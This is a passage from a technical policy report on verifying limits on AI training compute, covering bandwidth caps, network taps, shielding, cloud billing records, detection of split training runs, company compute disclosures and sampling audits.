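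Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software calculated a speed of 54% of peak when the counters showed 26%, because it had overestimated the model's operations by a factor of about three. Pedersen and colleagues found the error while looking for inefficient jobs. A company could make the same mistake in a declaration to a regulator, so the regulator would have reason to ask about a mismatch between declared and measured computation before treating it as evidence of cheating.

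Signed counters would also supply the clock speed needed for re-execution. The verifier would then have a direct measure of computation and would use the power meter mainly to check that the counters were accurate.

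## Monitoring and limiting network bandwidth

GPUs in different parts of a cluster must keep exchanging gradients to train one model together, which moves far more data than sending text to and from a finished model. A verifier can use this difference by tapping the network and examining the traffic, or by capping the speed of the links so that a large training run takes too long to be worthwhile.

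### Gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. A pod is a group of GPUs with fast links to one another. In each training step, every pod had to send a gradient with one number for each of the model's 405 billion weights, then receive the combined gradient from all the pods. At two bytes per number, that is about 810 gigabytes each way. A step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod needed about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

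A pod running inference needs only to receive prompts and return answers. At the speeds Meta published, 128 GPUs could read about 40,000 tokens a second. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary, so the stream comes to 85 kilobytes a second. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth more promising to monitor than power and similar readings. An operator can add decoy traffic to a link but can't cut the real traffic below what the training method requires. The operator can lower that requirement only by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often, and both can harm learning. A bandwidth cap slows a hidden training run even if nobody detects or suspects it, and the verifier never has to see the operator's code, weights or data.

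### A cap of one megabit a second

Scher and Thiergart allow for an operator who compresses the gradients by a factor of 100 and exchanges them 100 times less often. Each pod would then need 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest an illustrative cap of 125 kilobytes a second, or one megabit a second (Mb/s). This is slightly more than inference needs but about 105 times too slow for the training, so a 60-day run would take about 17 years. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that under slower AI progress, a run is not worthwhile if it takes more than 740 days. To finish in that time, the operator would have to cut the traffic by a further factor of eight or nine.

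The operator could instead divide the model's layers among the pods, which would then exchange intermediate results rather than gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that such a run could process about 12.5 tokens a second under the cap, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

The cap could be a network switch with a slow and a fast setting, which inspectors and cameras can monitor. Scher and Thiergart think such equipment could be ready in less than two years and would work with existing chips. But a state that left the agreement could easily restore the fast links. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes limits built into the chips, in firmware or dedicated circuits, which would be harder to undo.

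### Costs to honest operators

At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the fast link briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to watch these openings, because an operator could use them to combine copies of a model trained separately in different pods. But at 6.2 seconds per step, the copies would train separately for about 28,000 steps between openings, far more than the 500 in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite.

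The allowance for text may be too small for newer hardware. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers GPUs that each serve thousands of tokens a second. At 3,000 tokens a second each, a pod of 128 GPUs would need 6.5 Mb/s for the tokens alone. Raising the cap to 7 Mb/s would reduce the slowdown from 105 times to 15 times, and the 60-day run would then take 900 days, not much longer than Rahman's 740-day limit.

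Compression could ease this conflict. Scher and Thiergart think it could shrink a token from 17 bits to less than one. The cap could also be looser if AI kept progressing at its current pace, because Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run would then be about four and a half months. A cap of about 45 Mb/s would be enough to make the 60-day run take longer than that.

Images, audio and video need much more bandwidth than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the rest more closely.

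Large text services also use fast links between pods, because they often run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. The prefill GPUs have to send the decode GPUs the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far and is much larger than the text. For comparison, the output of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B for one token is 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, about 15,000 times the 17 bits that identify the token. Under a strict cap, an operator would have to keep both stages in the same pod. MIRI says this should usually be possible, since a pod normally has room for several groups of prefill GPUs and several groups of decode GPUs, but it doesn't estimate how much efficiency the operator would lose.

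Larger pods would reduce that loss but allow more training inside each one. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations a year, so a pod of that size would need about six years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25. MIRI's example pod, which has eight racks of newer Blackwell GPUs, could reach the threshold in about seven months without sending any gradients outside, though reaching 10^26 would take about six years.

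A cap also does little to slow a developer who uses most of its computation to generate synthetic training data, because that work is inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that caps could become much less effective if AI development shifted toward this kind of work.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The main long-term threat to a bandwidth cap is that training may come to need less communication. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps. The sites then combine their changes and start the next round from the same weights. Exchanging changes every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100. Compression can reduce it further, for example by storing each change in fewer bits or sending only the largest changes.

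For a model with 100 billion parameters, if the update for each parameter takes two bytes, one uncompressed exchange sends 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits, in each direction. The table shows how long the transfer takes in one direction.

| Link speed | One uncompressed exchange | Compressed 100 times | Compressed 100 times and sent every 100 steps, average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits a second | 5 years | 19 days | 4.4 hours |
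| 1 megabit a second | 19 days | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 100 gigabits a second | 16 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

At 100 Mb/s, a speed many homes have, the two savings together reduce the delay from 4.4 hours per step to 1.6 seconds. A delay that short need not leave the GPUs idle, because they can compute while the data is on its way. At 1 Mb/s, they would spend most of their time waiting.

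A combined 10,000-fold reduction in communication is at or beyond the limit of the published methods. In early tests that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 150 million parameters learned about as well as usual with an exchange every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than usual with an exchange every 125 steps, and worse still with one every 500. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 3,000 times less communication than standard training.

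The most thorough tests come from Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the model into 24 parts and send one part after each step, so each part synchronizes every 24 steps and the traffic stays fairly even. A site that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the others. In a simulation of a model with 5 billion parameters, eight data centers and one-second steps, they calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time:

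| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 198 gigabits a second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 3.3 gigabits a second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.84 gigabits a second |

With five-second steps, the last figure falls to 0.17 gigabits a second, which is still 170 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

Compressing the updates to 4 bits raised a small model's prediction error by 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. With eight sites, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored about as well as models trained in the standard way. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, that the links ran at 2–5 gigabits a second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

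By May 2026, the largest published run of this kind was Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a method that divides the weights into blocks of about 4,000 and sends only the largest changes in each. Each participant saves the unsent changes and adds them to later updates. According to Rahman, this compressed the traffic by a factor of 146 with negligible harm to the model, and the hardware spent 94.5% of the time computing. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold.

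### The price of low bandwidth

Rahman uses these and earlier results in a simulator that estimates the cost of training across many small sites. Each site has less computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which a 2025 treaty proposal would require registration. For a training run of 10^25 operations over 100 Mb/s links, the estimated hardware cost is about three times that of a run at a single site.

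The hardware costs about four times as much at 30 Mb/s as at 100 Mb/s, and about 90 times as much at 10 Mb/s, though the 10 Mb/s run would produce a better model. Limiting network speed therefore does little to deter such runs until the limit is well below the speed of an ordinary home connection.

In the simulator, combining many copies of the model that have trained on different data wastes the most computation, between 10% and 85% depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. Exchanging updates less often typically wastes 2–10%, and compression wastes about 1%. For the run at 100 Mb/s, the losses add up to a learning cost of about 170%.

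Small sites also have limited memory, so the operator has to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal. Rahman estimates that a well-designed central run would need only 6.4 × 10^24 operations to get the same result. This estimate probably overstates the penalty, because developers often choose smaller models anyway to make inference cheaper.

Low bandwidth is a much stronger deterrent for the largest runs. The simulator estimates that the hardware for a hidden run would cost $31 million for 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26, about 120 times as much for ten times the computation. The second figure is especially uncertain. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also says it is unclear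 how far these methods can keep up with training in large data centers.

A bandwidth cap is practical only in declared data centers, where the verifier can inspect the network equipment. Rahman calculates that the sites in a hidden training run above 10^25 operations could each use less than 40 Mb/s, so regulators would have to slow everyone's internet service to stop them. Monitoring internet traffic would be even less effective, since most of it is encrypted and an operator could vary the timing of its transmissions without slowing the training.

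Rahman favors countering hidden sites by keeping track of chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting at short notice. The registration rule could also cover clusters with more memory than 16 H100s, even if they compute no faster. Each unregistered site would then have to hold a smaller model, which Rahman estimates would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%.

### Network taps

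A verifier that can't impose a strict cap can leave the links fast and tap them. The simplest tap, which counts how much data passes, would easily reveal standard training across pods. But a company that moves large KV caches could have enough permitted traffic to hide a low-communication training run. MIRI allows several gigabits a second per pod for customer traffic alone, about as much as Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run needed.

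A tap that records the content gives much stronger evidence. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a system that would keep this content confidential:

1. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, signs it and sends it to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself.
2. Later, the verifier chooses random samples, and the operator has to load them into isolated computers on site.
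3. Those computers check that the samples match the hashes, then run the declared work again to see whether it produces the same traffic.
4. The verifier receives only the information that both sides agreed to disclose.

The operator can't replace the records afterward because the verifier already has the hashes. The check could also show which model was running, which would help enforce rules on deployment as well as training. Cankaya warns that a hardware or software error could cause a mismatch, and that the parties would need an agreed way to investigate it. The aim is to keep the cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

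The difficult part is analyzing the traffic to establish that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also expect the strongest taps to require new designs for the hardware around the chips.

### Blocking hidden links

Bandwidth caps and network taps work only if data travels through cables the verifier knows about. A state that owns the building might conceal another link. MIRI proposes limiting such links to a few kilobits per second, because blocking them completely would cost far more.

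This limit seems low enough to make large training runs impractical. In the example above, each step would take 4.4 hours over a link of 10 kilobits per second, even after both savings, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. MIRI calculates that copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

The limit rests on a result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. The most data a link can carry in a second is

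C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. The verifier can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals ten billion times, but a GPU rack needs openings for air, power and cables, so MIRI combines simpler shielding with other defenses.

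One example design surrounds eight racks with sheet metal and places a radio jammer inside. The verifier knows the jamming signal, so its receiver can subtract that signal and detect any others. Filters on the power cables remove most signals sent along them, and gaps or flexible mounts stop vibrations from passing between the racks and the building. Where an optical fiber leaves the enclosure, the verifier's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, so that only the expected data passes through. Inspectors also open randomly chosen servers and look for parts that shouldn't be there.

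MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000–150,000 for eight racks, about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. Power filters are probably the largest expense. Training clusters could cost more to protect because they may need hundreds of optical converters per pod, which would add several percent to the price of the servers. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

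These figures come from a three-week survey, not a working system. MIRI expects the parties to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design. If time were short, they could start by defending against the fastest links that an operator could create without hiding any new hardware, then add the other defenses as suppliers produced more filters.

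## Finding split runs and false labels in cloud and company records

Records cost less than taps, shielding and sealed meters, which all need equipment that somebody has to build and guard. Cloud companies already know who rents their machines and for how long, and an AI company could keep a similar record of its own work. But without slowing the GPUs much, a customer can split one training run among several accounts so that each record looks harmless, and a company can log its training as something else.

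### What cloud companies record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. The cloud companies would secure customers' models, keep records, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. Some of the records they could use are easier for customers to falsify than others.

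| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the work, probably at some cost in speed |
| Processor and memory activity | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably at some cost in speed |
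| Code, data and training settings | No | – |

Billing records are the most reliable of these. They give the customer's compute budget, an estimate of the most work the customer can have done:

budget = number of GPUs × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of peak speed performs about 3 × 10^24 operations. No training run in that account can be larger than this total, but the customer might equally have used the chips for many small runs or for inference.

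Heim and colleagues suggest finding out which by asking customers with large clusters to declare what they are doing, then checking the declaration with a classifier. Earlier researchers trained classifiers on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT cluster and reached 95% accuracy at telling ten AI model designs apart. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

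### Legal duties of cloud companies

Under the European and Californian thresholds, developers must report. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, also called for these companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

A new export-control rule has imposed a different kind of duty since November 19, 2026. Until then, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 government opinion that export controls did not cover cloud computing. BIS (2026), the bureau that enforces the controls, says the new rule is meant to close the gap.

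Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

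The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would perform about 10^25 operations in a year.

A data center has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, but not what they are computing. The limit covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. That should stop a customer from avoiding the limit by spreading its rental across one operator's linked sites, but the definition seems to leave out rentals from unconnected companies.

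### Splitting a run over time

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) examine how a customer might split a run to stay below a reporting threshold. The term "structuring" comes from banking, where it means breaking up a large payment so that no part is big enough for the bank to report.

In the sequential form, the customer trains for a while in one account, saves the model, and continues in another. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest form because the training itself hardly changes. They don't estimate the added time, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the model has 405 billion weights and a saved copy takes 12 bytes per weight, including the optimizer's data. The copy is then about 4.9 terabytes and takes 65 minutes to move at 10 gigabits a second. A run of 10^26 operations must be split into at least 11 parts to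 keep each below 10^25. The ten transfers between them add about 11 hours, or less than 0.5% of a 100-day run.

Coordination probably costs more than the transfers, because the customer has to find a large cluster that is free at the right time for each part of the run, then get the software working on it.

Although each part is small, it runs as fast as the undivided run would. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that cloud companies track operations per second as well as the total, and Seferis and Fist build their detection method around this idea. They assume that developers won't accept a training run longer than about 18 months, and they set the speed limit so low that a reportable run would take at least three years. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, the limit is

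R = 10^25 / (3 years) ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 operations a second

which is about 260 H100s at 40% of full speed. For 10^26, it is about 2,600.

The method first compares each job's total operations, speed, and bandwidth between machines with set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only some counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the parts of a split run would fall below it. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26. The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period and marks the customer for inspection if the combined total or speed is too high.

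A company that serves a chatbot from 300 H100s would exceed the speed limit for 10^25 without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect fewer than ten cloud companies, with few customers, to be able to host the largest runs. Accepting them is reasonable at 10^26, but the limit for 10^25 would also flag clusters of several hundred GPUs, which are much more common.

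The problem also grows with time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. To keep catching models of the same ability, the regulator would have to lower the speed limit from 260 H100s to about 87 after one year and 29 after two.

### Splitting a run between companies

In the parallel form, copies of the model train at the same time under several accounts and periodically combine their updates. All the clusters have to be available at once, and the run may lose some efficiency because the copies communicate less than in ordinary training. Google DeepMind's eight-site tests suggest that the loss could be small with only a few large sites.

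Each account now runs at only a fraction of full speed, so Seferis and Fist add a fourth limit, on the data that separate jobs exchange. They add together any jobs that exchange more than this limit. They argue that even training with a thousandth of the usual communication would stand out, because a training job normally has no reason to send much data outside its cluster.

A split run that trains a model with 100 billion weights and sends two bytes per weight in each of 100,000 steps would transmit 20,000 terabytes in each direction. Cutting that to a thousandth would leave 20 terabytes, which over 100 days averages about 19 megabits a second. Customers may move that much for backups or new datasets, so the volume alone is weak evidence of a split run. It would be stronger evidence if one cloud company recorded data leaving for a second and the second recorded the same amount arriving,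 but the two would have to compare their records.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parts can train almost independently. This might be possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Other researchers have trained such parts separately and merged them at the end, though only on a small scale. The method would also miss a customer who removes the safety training from a published model, since this takes very little computation.

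### Recognizing and sharing

The speed limit loses most of its effect if cloud companies don't share information. Suppose a customer stays just below the three-year limit at each of two such companies. If the two clusters train one model efficiently, the run takes 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist think a developer would accept. With k companies, it takes 3/k years.

Sharing helps only if the companies also recognize the work as possible training. Suppose a customer divides a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations equally among four companies, so the regulator needs reports from at least three of them to see a total above 10^25. If each company has an independent 80% chance of recognizing and reporting its part, the regulator has an 82% chance of discovering the run. If one of the four is in a country that doesn't take part, the other three must all report, and the chance falls to 51%.

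Simple limits on size and speed are hard to evade because disguises can add activity but can't remove the operations training requires. However, these limits also flag a lot of inference. A cloud company could use a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's to dismiss many of these false alarms, but it would also dismiss some disguised training.

Even complete reports are of little use if the regulator can't tell that several accounts belong to the same customer. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter identity checks that banks use for high-risk clients, which can include investigating who ultimately controls a company. Few customers have very large clusters, so these checks might be affordable.

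Seferis and Fist say the reporting between companies is only partly in place. They consider the main obstacle political, because the United States, Europe and China would have to cooperate. They haven't tested their method on real or simulated records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

### Published accounts of a company's computing

Some leading AI companies run their own data centers, so no independent cloud company keeps the records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that such companies publish how they divide their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and let outside auditors check the figures. The aim is to support a cap on "capabilities R&D", work that makes AI systems more capable.

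Each company would log every job with its GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any jobs or AI agents they started. For inference jobs, it would include the model, the number of tokens and usually the text itself.

The company would then convert all its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. It would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle. In one example from Dean and Larsen, capabilities R&D takes 64% of the computing power, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle.

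Dean and Larsen list seven ways to make these figures wrong. Five affect how jobs are logged, and two affect how the logs are turned into a published total. They are particularly worried about two of the seven that can happen without deliberate lying: using computers outside the company and classifying capabilities research as something else. Staff under pressure to meet a target might gradually do more of both. Executives might also deceive the auditors, or employees might hide work from the executives.

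Misclassification is hard to prevent because Dean and Larsen have no precise definition of capabilities research. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) similarly warn that unclear counting rules create loopholes in laws with cost or computation thresholds. For example, a company might generate data for a safety project and later use it to train a more capable model.

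### Testing the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their system too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. The 6% figure is a judgment about a proposed system rather than a measured error rate, and in the blog version of the proposal (2026) they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

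The estimate holds only if the combined error from unlogged work, outside computing, false labels and conversions between GPU types stays within 6%. Ordinary accounting errors partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low. A company trying to hide research would push all four errors in the same direction, so errors of 2% each would add up to 8%.

Some work is also difficult to audit because the log has no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has cut back its capabilities research, customers use 51% of the computing power. If a fifth of that were under such contracts, auditors could not read the text behind about 10% of the company's computing. They could still check the model, the account and the number of tokens, but the 6% estimate depends on how well those checks work.

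Idle hardware is another large category. If a company has 100,000 H100s and reports 7% of them as idle, those GPUs could perform almost 9 × 10^25 operations a year at 40% of full speed. A power meter would help, because energy totals are most informative when a GPU has little or no declared work.

The auditor would need other companies' records to find computing done outside the company. Cloud billing records suit this well because the customer can hardly alter them. They wouldn't reveal whether a company used a competitor's AI model for its own research, another loophole mentioned in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026).

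Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could be using 21%. That is 40% more than allowed, but far below the 64% in the first example. The same error would be much too large for enforcing a threshold on individual runs, because 6% of 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations a year, more than seven times the European Union's threshold. Cankaya similarly expects that checking only totals, such as the share of computing used for training, would not be enough to stop a state from developing AI in secret.

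### Re-executing a random sample

Auditors can test individual entries by re-executing the recorded work on hardware they trust. If a company logged training as inference, running the declared model on the declared prompts won't reproduce the GPUs' output. As in Cankaya's system, the company has to hand over hashes of its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the auditor checks n at random. As with Shavit's chip inspections, the chance of finding at least one false record is

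P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1%, 300 checks give a 95% chance. For small f, the auditor needs about 3/f checks for that level of confidence.

| False share of records (f) | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many records there are, so auditing a very large company takes little more work than auditing a small one. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day. One million checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if three in every million were false.

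The auditor should sample records in proportion to their GPU-hours. Otherwise, a training run logged as a single job could be one entry among millions of short inference requests. With weighted sampling, f becomes the share of computing power that is falsely recorded. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would take up about 0.8% of a year's work on 100,000 H100s, and about 380 checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. For a run of 10^26 operations, 37 checks would be enough. The company would also have to save its long jobs at regular intervals so that the auditor could repeat a short segment instead of weeks of training.

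Dean and Larsen also propose a simpler test. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities research, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing power they use. If falsely labeled projects used 6% of that computing power, the sample would include at least one of them 84% of the time. At 1%, the chance would be 26% per report, but over 99.9% in a year of reports every two weeks. These figures assume that readers would recognize the false label, even though the company may have written the description.

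Checking a sample of records can deter cheating even if it misses some false ones. Cankaya notes that an operator who wants to stay undetected has no reason to cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their figures where a false statement has legal consequences, first under California's SB 53 and eventually in their financial reports.

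### Work that nobody recorded

The formula applies only to records that exist, so even checking every log entry won't reveal a training run the company never logged. Lifland similarly argues that auditors have to check both that the computing they can see matches the company's account and that there isn't more they can't see.

An auditor can check the log against the hardware. The GPU-hours in the log, plus idle GPU-hours, should equal the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours in the period. This exposes gaps in the log if the auditor knows about all the GPUs and the company hasn't overstated other jobs to fill the gaps.

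An auditor could check more independently by tapping the cluster's network, an approach that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops further. The auditor could then sample from the traffic instead of the company's own list. An unlogged job that sent data through a tap would leave traffic with no matching log entry, but a tap wouldn't record work that stayed entirely inside the cluster.

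### Results that don't match exactly

Re-executing honestly reported work can also give a different result. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order may depend on the GPU type and on which other requests the GPU was processing. Occasionally the difference changes which token a language model chooses.

According to the online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the normal mismatch rate in current prototypes is about 1%. If 1% of honest records failed the check, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms. With f = 1%, the sample would also contain about three false records, and the auditor couldn't tell these from the false alarms without more evidence.

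The problem may be smaller than this, as a reader explained in a reply to the essay. The 1% applies to individual tokens, not whole answers. Suppose the checker predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so that one mismatch doesn't affect the rest. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens would then have about 10 mismatches and, if they were independent, rarely more than 20. An answer from a different model would usually have far more. The operator might still replace a few carefully chosen tokens, but the checker can measure how unlikely each replacement was under the declared model, which limits what the operator could change.

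Some false records will probably pass the check anyway. If each check exposes a false record with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − fd)^n

With f = 1% and d = 50%, 300 checks have a 78% chance of success instead of 95%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to reach 95%.

Hardware faults and software bugs will cause some larger mismatches too. Cankaya warns that a cheater could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, and that a verifier who treated every bug as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would therefore have to test beforehand how often honest work produces such mismatches. In any investigation, inspectors would have to get more information at each stage until they found the cause.

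Companies can also use software that does its calculations in a fixed order. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use such software for training. DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal, while Thinking Machines puts it at 5%. At 5%, a company with 100,000 GPUs would lose the work of 5,000 of them, probably far more than the checks would use. The company can't limit this overhead to the sampled jobs, because it doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will choose.

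## Choosing thresholds and sensors from the measured costs

The measured costs of hiding can help set the size above which a treaty forbids undeclared training runs. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a site has 100,000 GPUs, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40% of an H100's full speed). The site would reach the limit in 29 days if it trained openly, and in 56 days if it used the disguise that hid best from the facility meter, which had a learning cost of 93%.

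In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the verifier caught 87% of runs with this disguise within a day. The run in the example would be less than 2% complete by then, so the 27 extra days matter less for detection than for what the verifier does afterward.

### Detection time and response time

After an alarm, the verifier has to get inspectors to the site and stop the run. Suppose this takes 14 days. The table shows how much of a 10^26 run is finished by then, if the verifier detects an open run almost immediately and a disguised one after a day.

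| GPUs at the site | Open run takes | Disguised run takes | Open run, share finished | Disguised run, share finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 56 days | 48% | 27% |
| 300,000 | 9.6 days | 19 days | 100% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 5.6 days | 100% | 100% |

An operator who expects inspectors to need two weeks completes more training by working openly than by disguising it. The disguise is worthwhile only if it has a good chance of escaping detection altogether.

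At the largest site, the run is over before anyone arrives, disguised or not. Lowering the limit has the same effect as enlarging the site, so at 10^25 operations the 100,000-GPU site would also finish in 2.9 days. The parties could station inspectors permanently at the largest sites or agree in advance that an alarm pauses the work. Otherwise, the lowest limit they can enforce in time is

limit = number of GPUs × useful speed × (detection time + response time)

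If inspectors take 14 days to respond, 100,000 GPUs could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations before they arrive, and a million GPUs could perform about 5 × 10^26. A two-day response would lower both figures by a factor of seven.

The longer run also gives other evidence more time to accumulate. This matters for the 13% of disguised runs that the meter failed to detect over the whole day, because more days of the same readings would not have exposed most of them. If whistleblowers, spot checks and other sources together have a 50% chance of exposing a run in 29 days, they have a 74% chance over 56 days, assuming a constant rate.

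The verifier can also use the slowdown when it checks a site's records. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that proves its compliance by showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or 8% of what 100,000 GPUs provide in a year, so the site would have to account for at least 92% of its GPU-hours. If a trusted meter covered the remaining hours and forced the operator to use the disguise that adds 93% to computing time, a hidden run would need 15% of the year's GPU-hours, and the verifier could accept somewhat less complete records.

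### Firms, states and patient operators

Whether a 93% cost deters anyone depends on what else the operator would do with the time and hardware.

The delay alone is a fairly small disadvantage, even for a company in a race. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as estimates cited by Seferis and Fist suggest, a competitor who starts 27 days later needs only about 8% less computation for the same result. The company loses more by not having 100,000 GPUs available for other work during those 27 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, those 65 million GPU-hours are worth $130 million, and the company could have used them to serve customers or develop its next model.

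The company could instead stop the disguised run after 29 days, but it would get only 52% as much effective training. At the same rate of progress, making up the difference through better methods would take about seven months. A company whose rivals release new models every few months might well decide that hiding isn't worth it, especially if it risked prosecution.

A state may care much less about the extra cost. Scher and Thiergart design their checks for well-resourced states, which could afford twice the hardware or wait another month. The trade in smuggled chips offers some evidence that high prices don't deter buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many restricted chips have reached China, describes one case where chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's prices resold for $103 million, and another where $180 million of chips resold for $230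 million. These buyers paid 28–106% extra, roughly the same range as the cost of the disguise. They had little reason to fear punishment, though, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

The penalty may therefore matter more than the slowdown. If detection only stops the run, the operator can try again. With a 13% chance of escaping each time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about half the time, and each failure would waste only a day or so of computing plus the time inspectors took to respond. Early detection deters an operator only if the penalty is much worse than losing that work.

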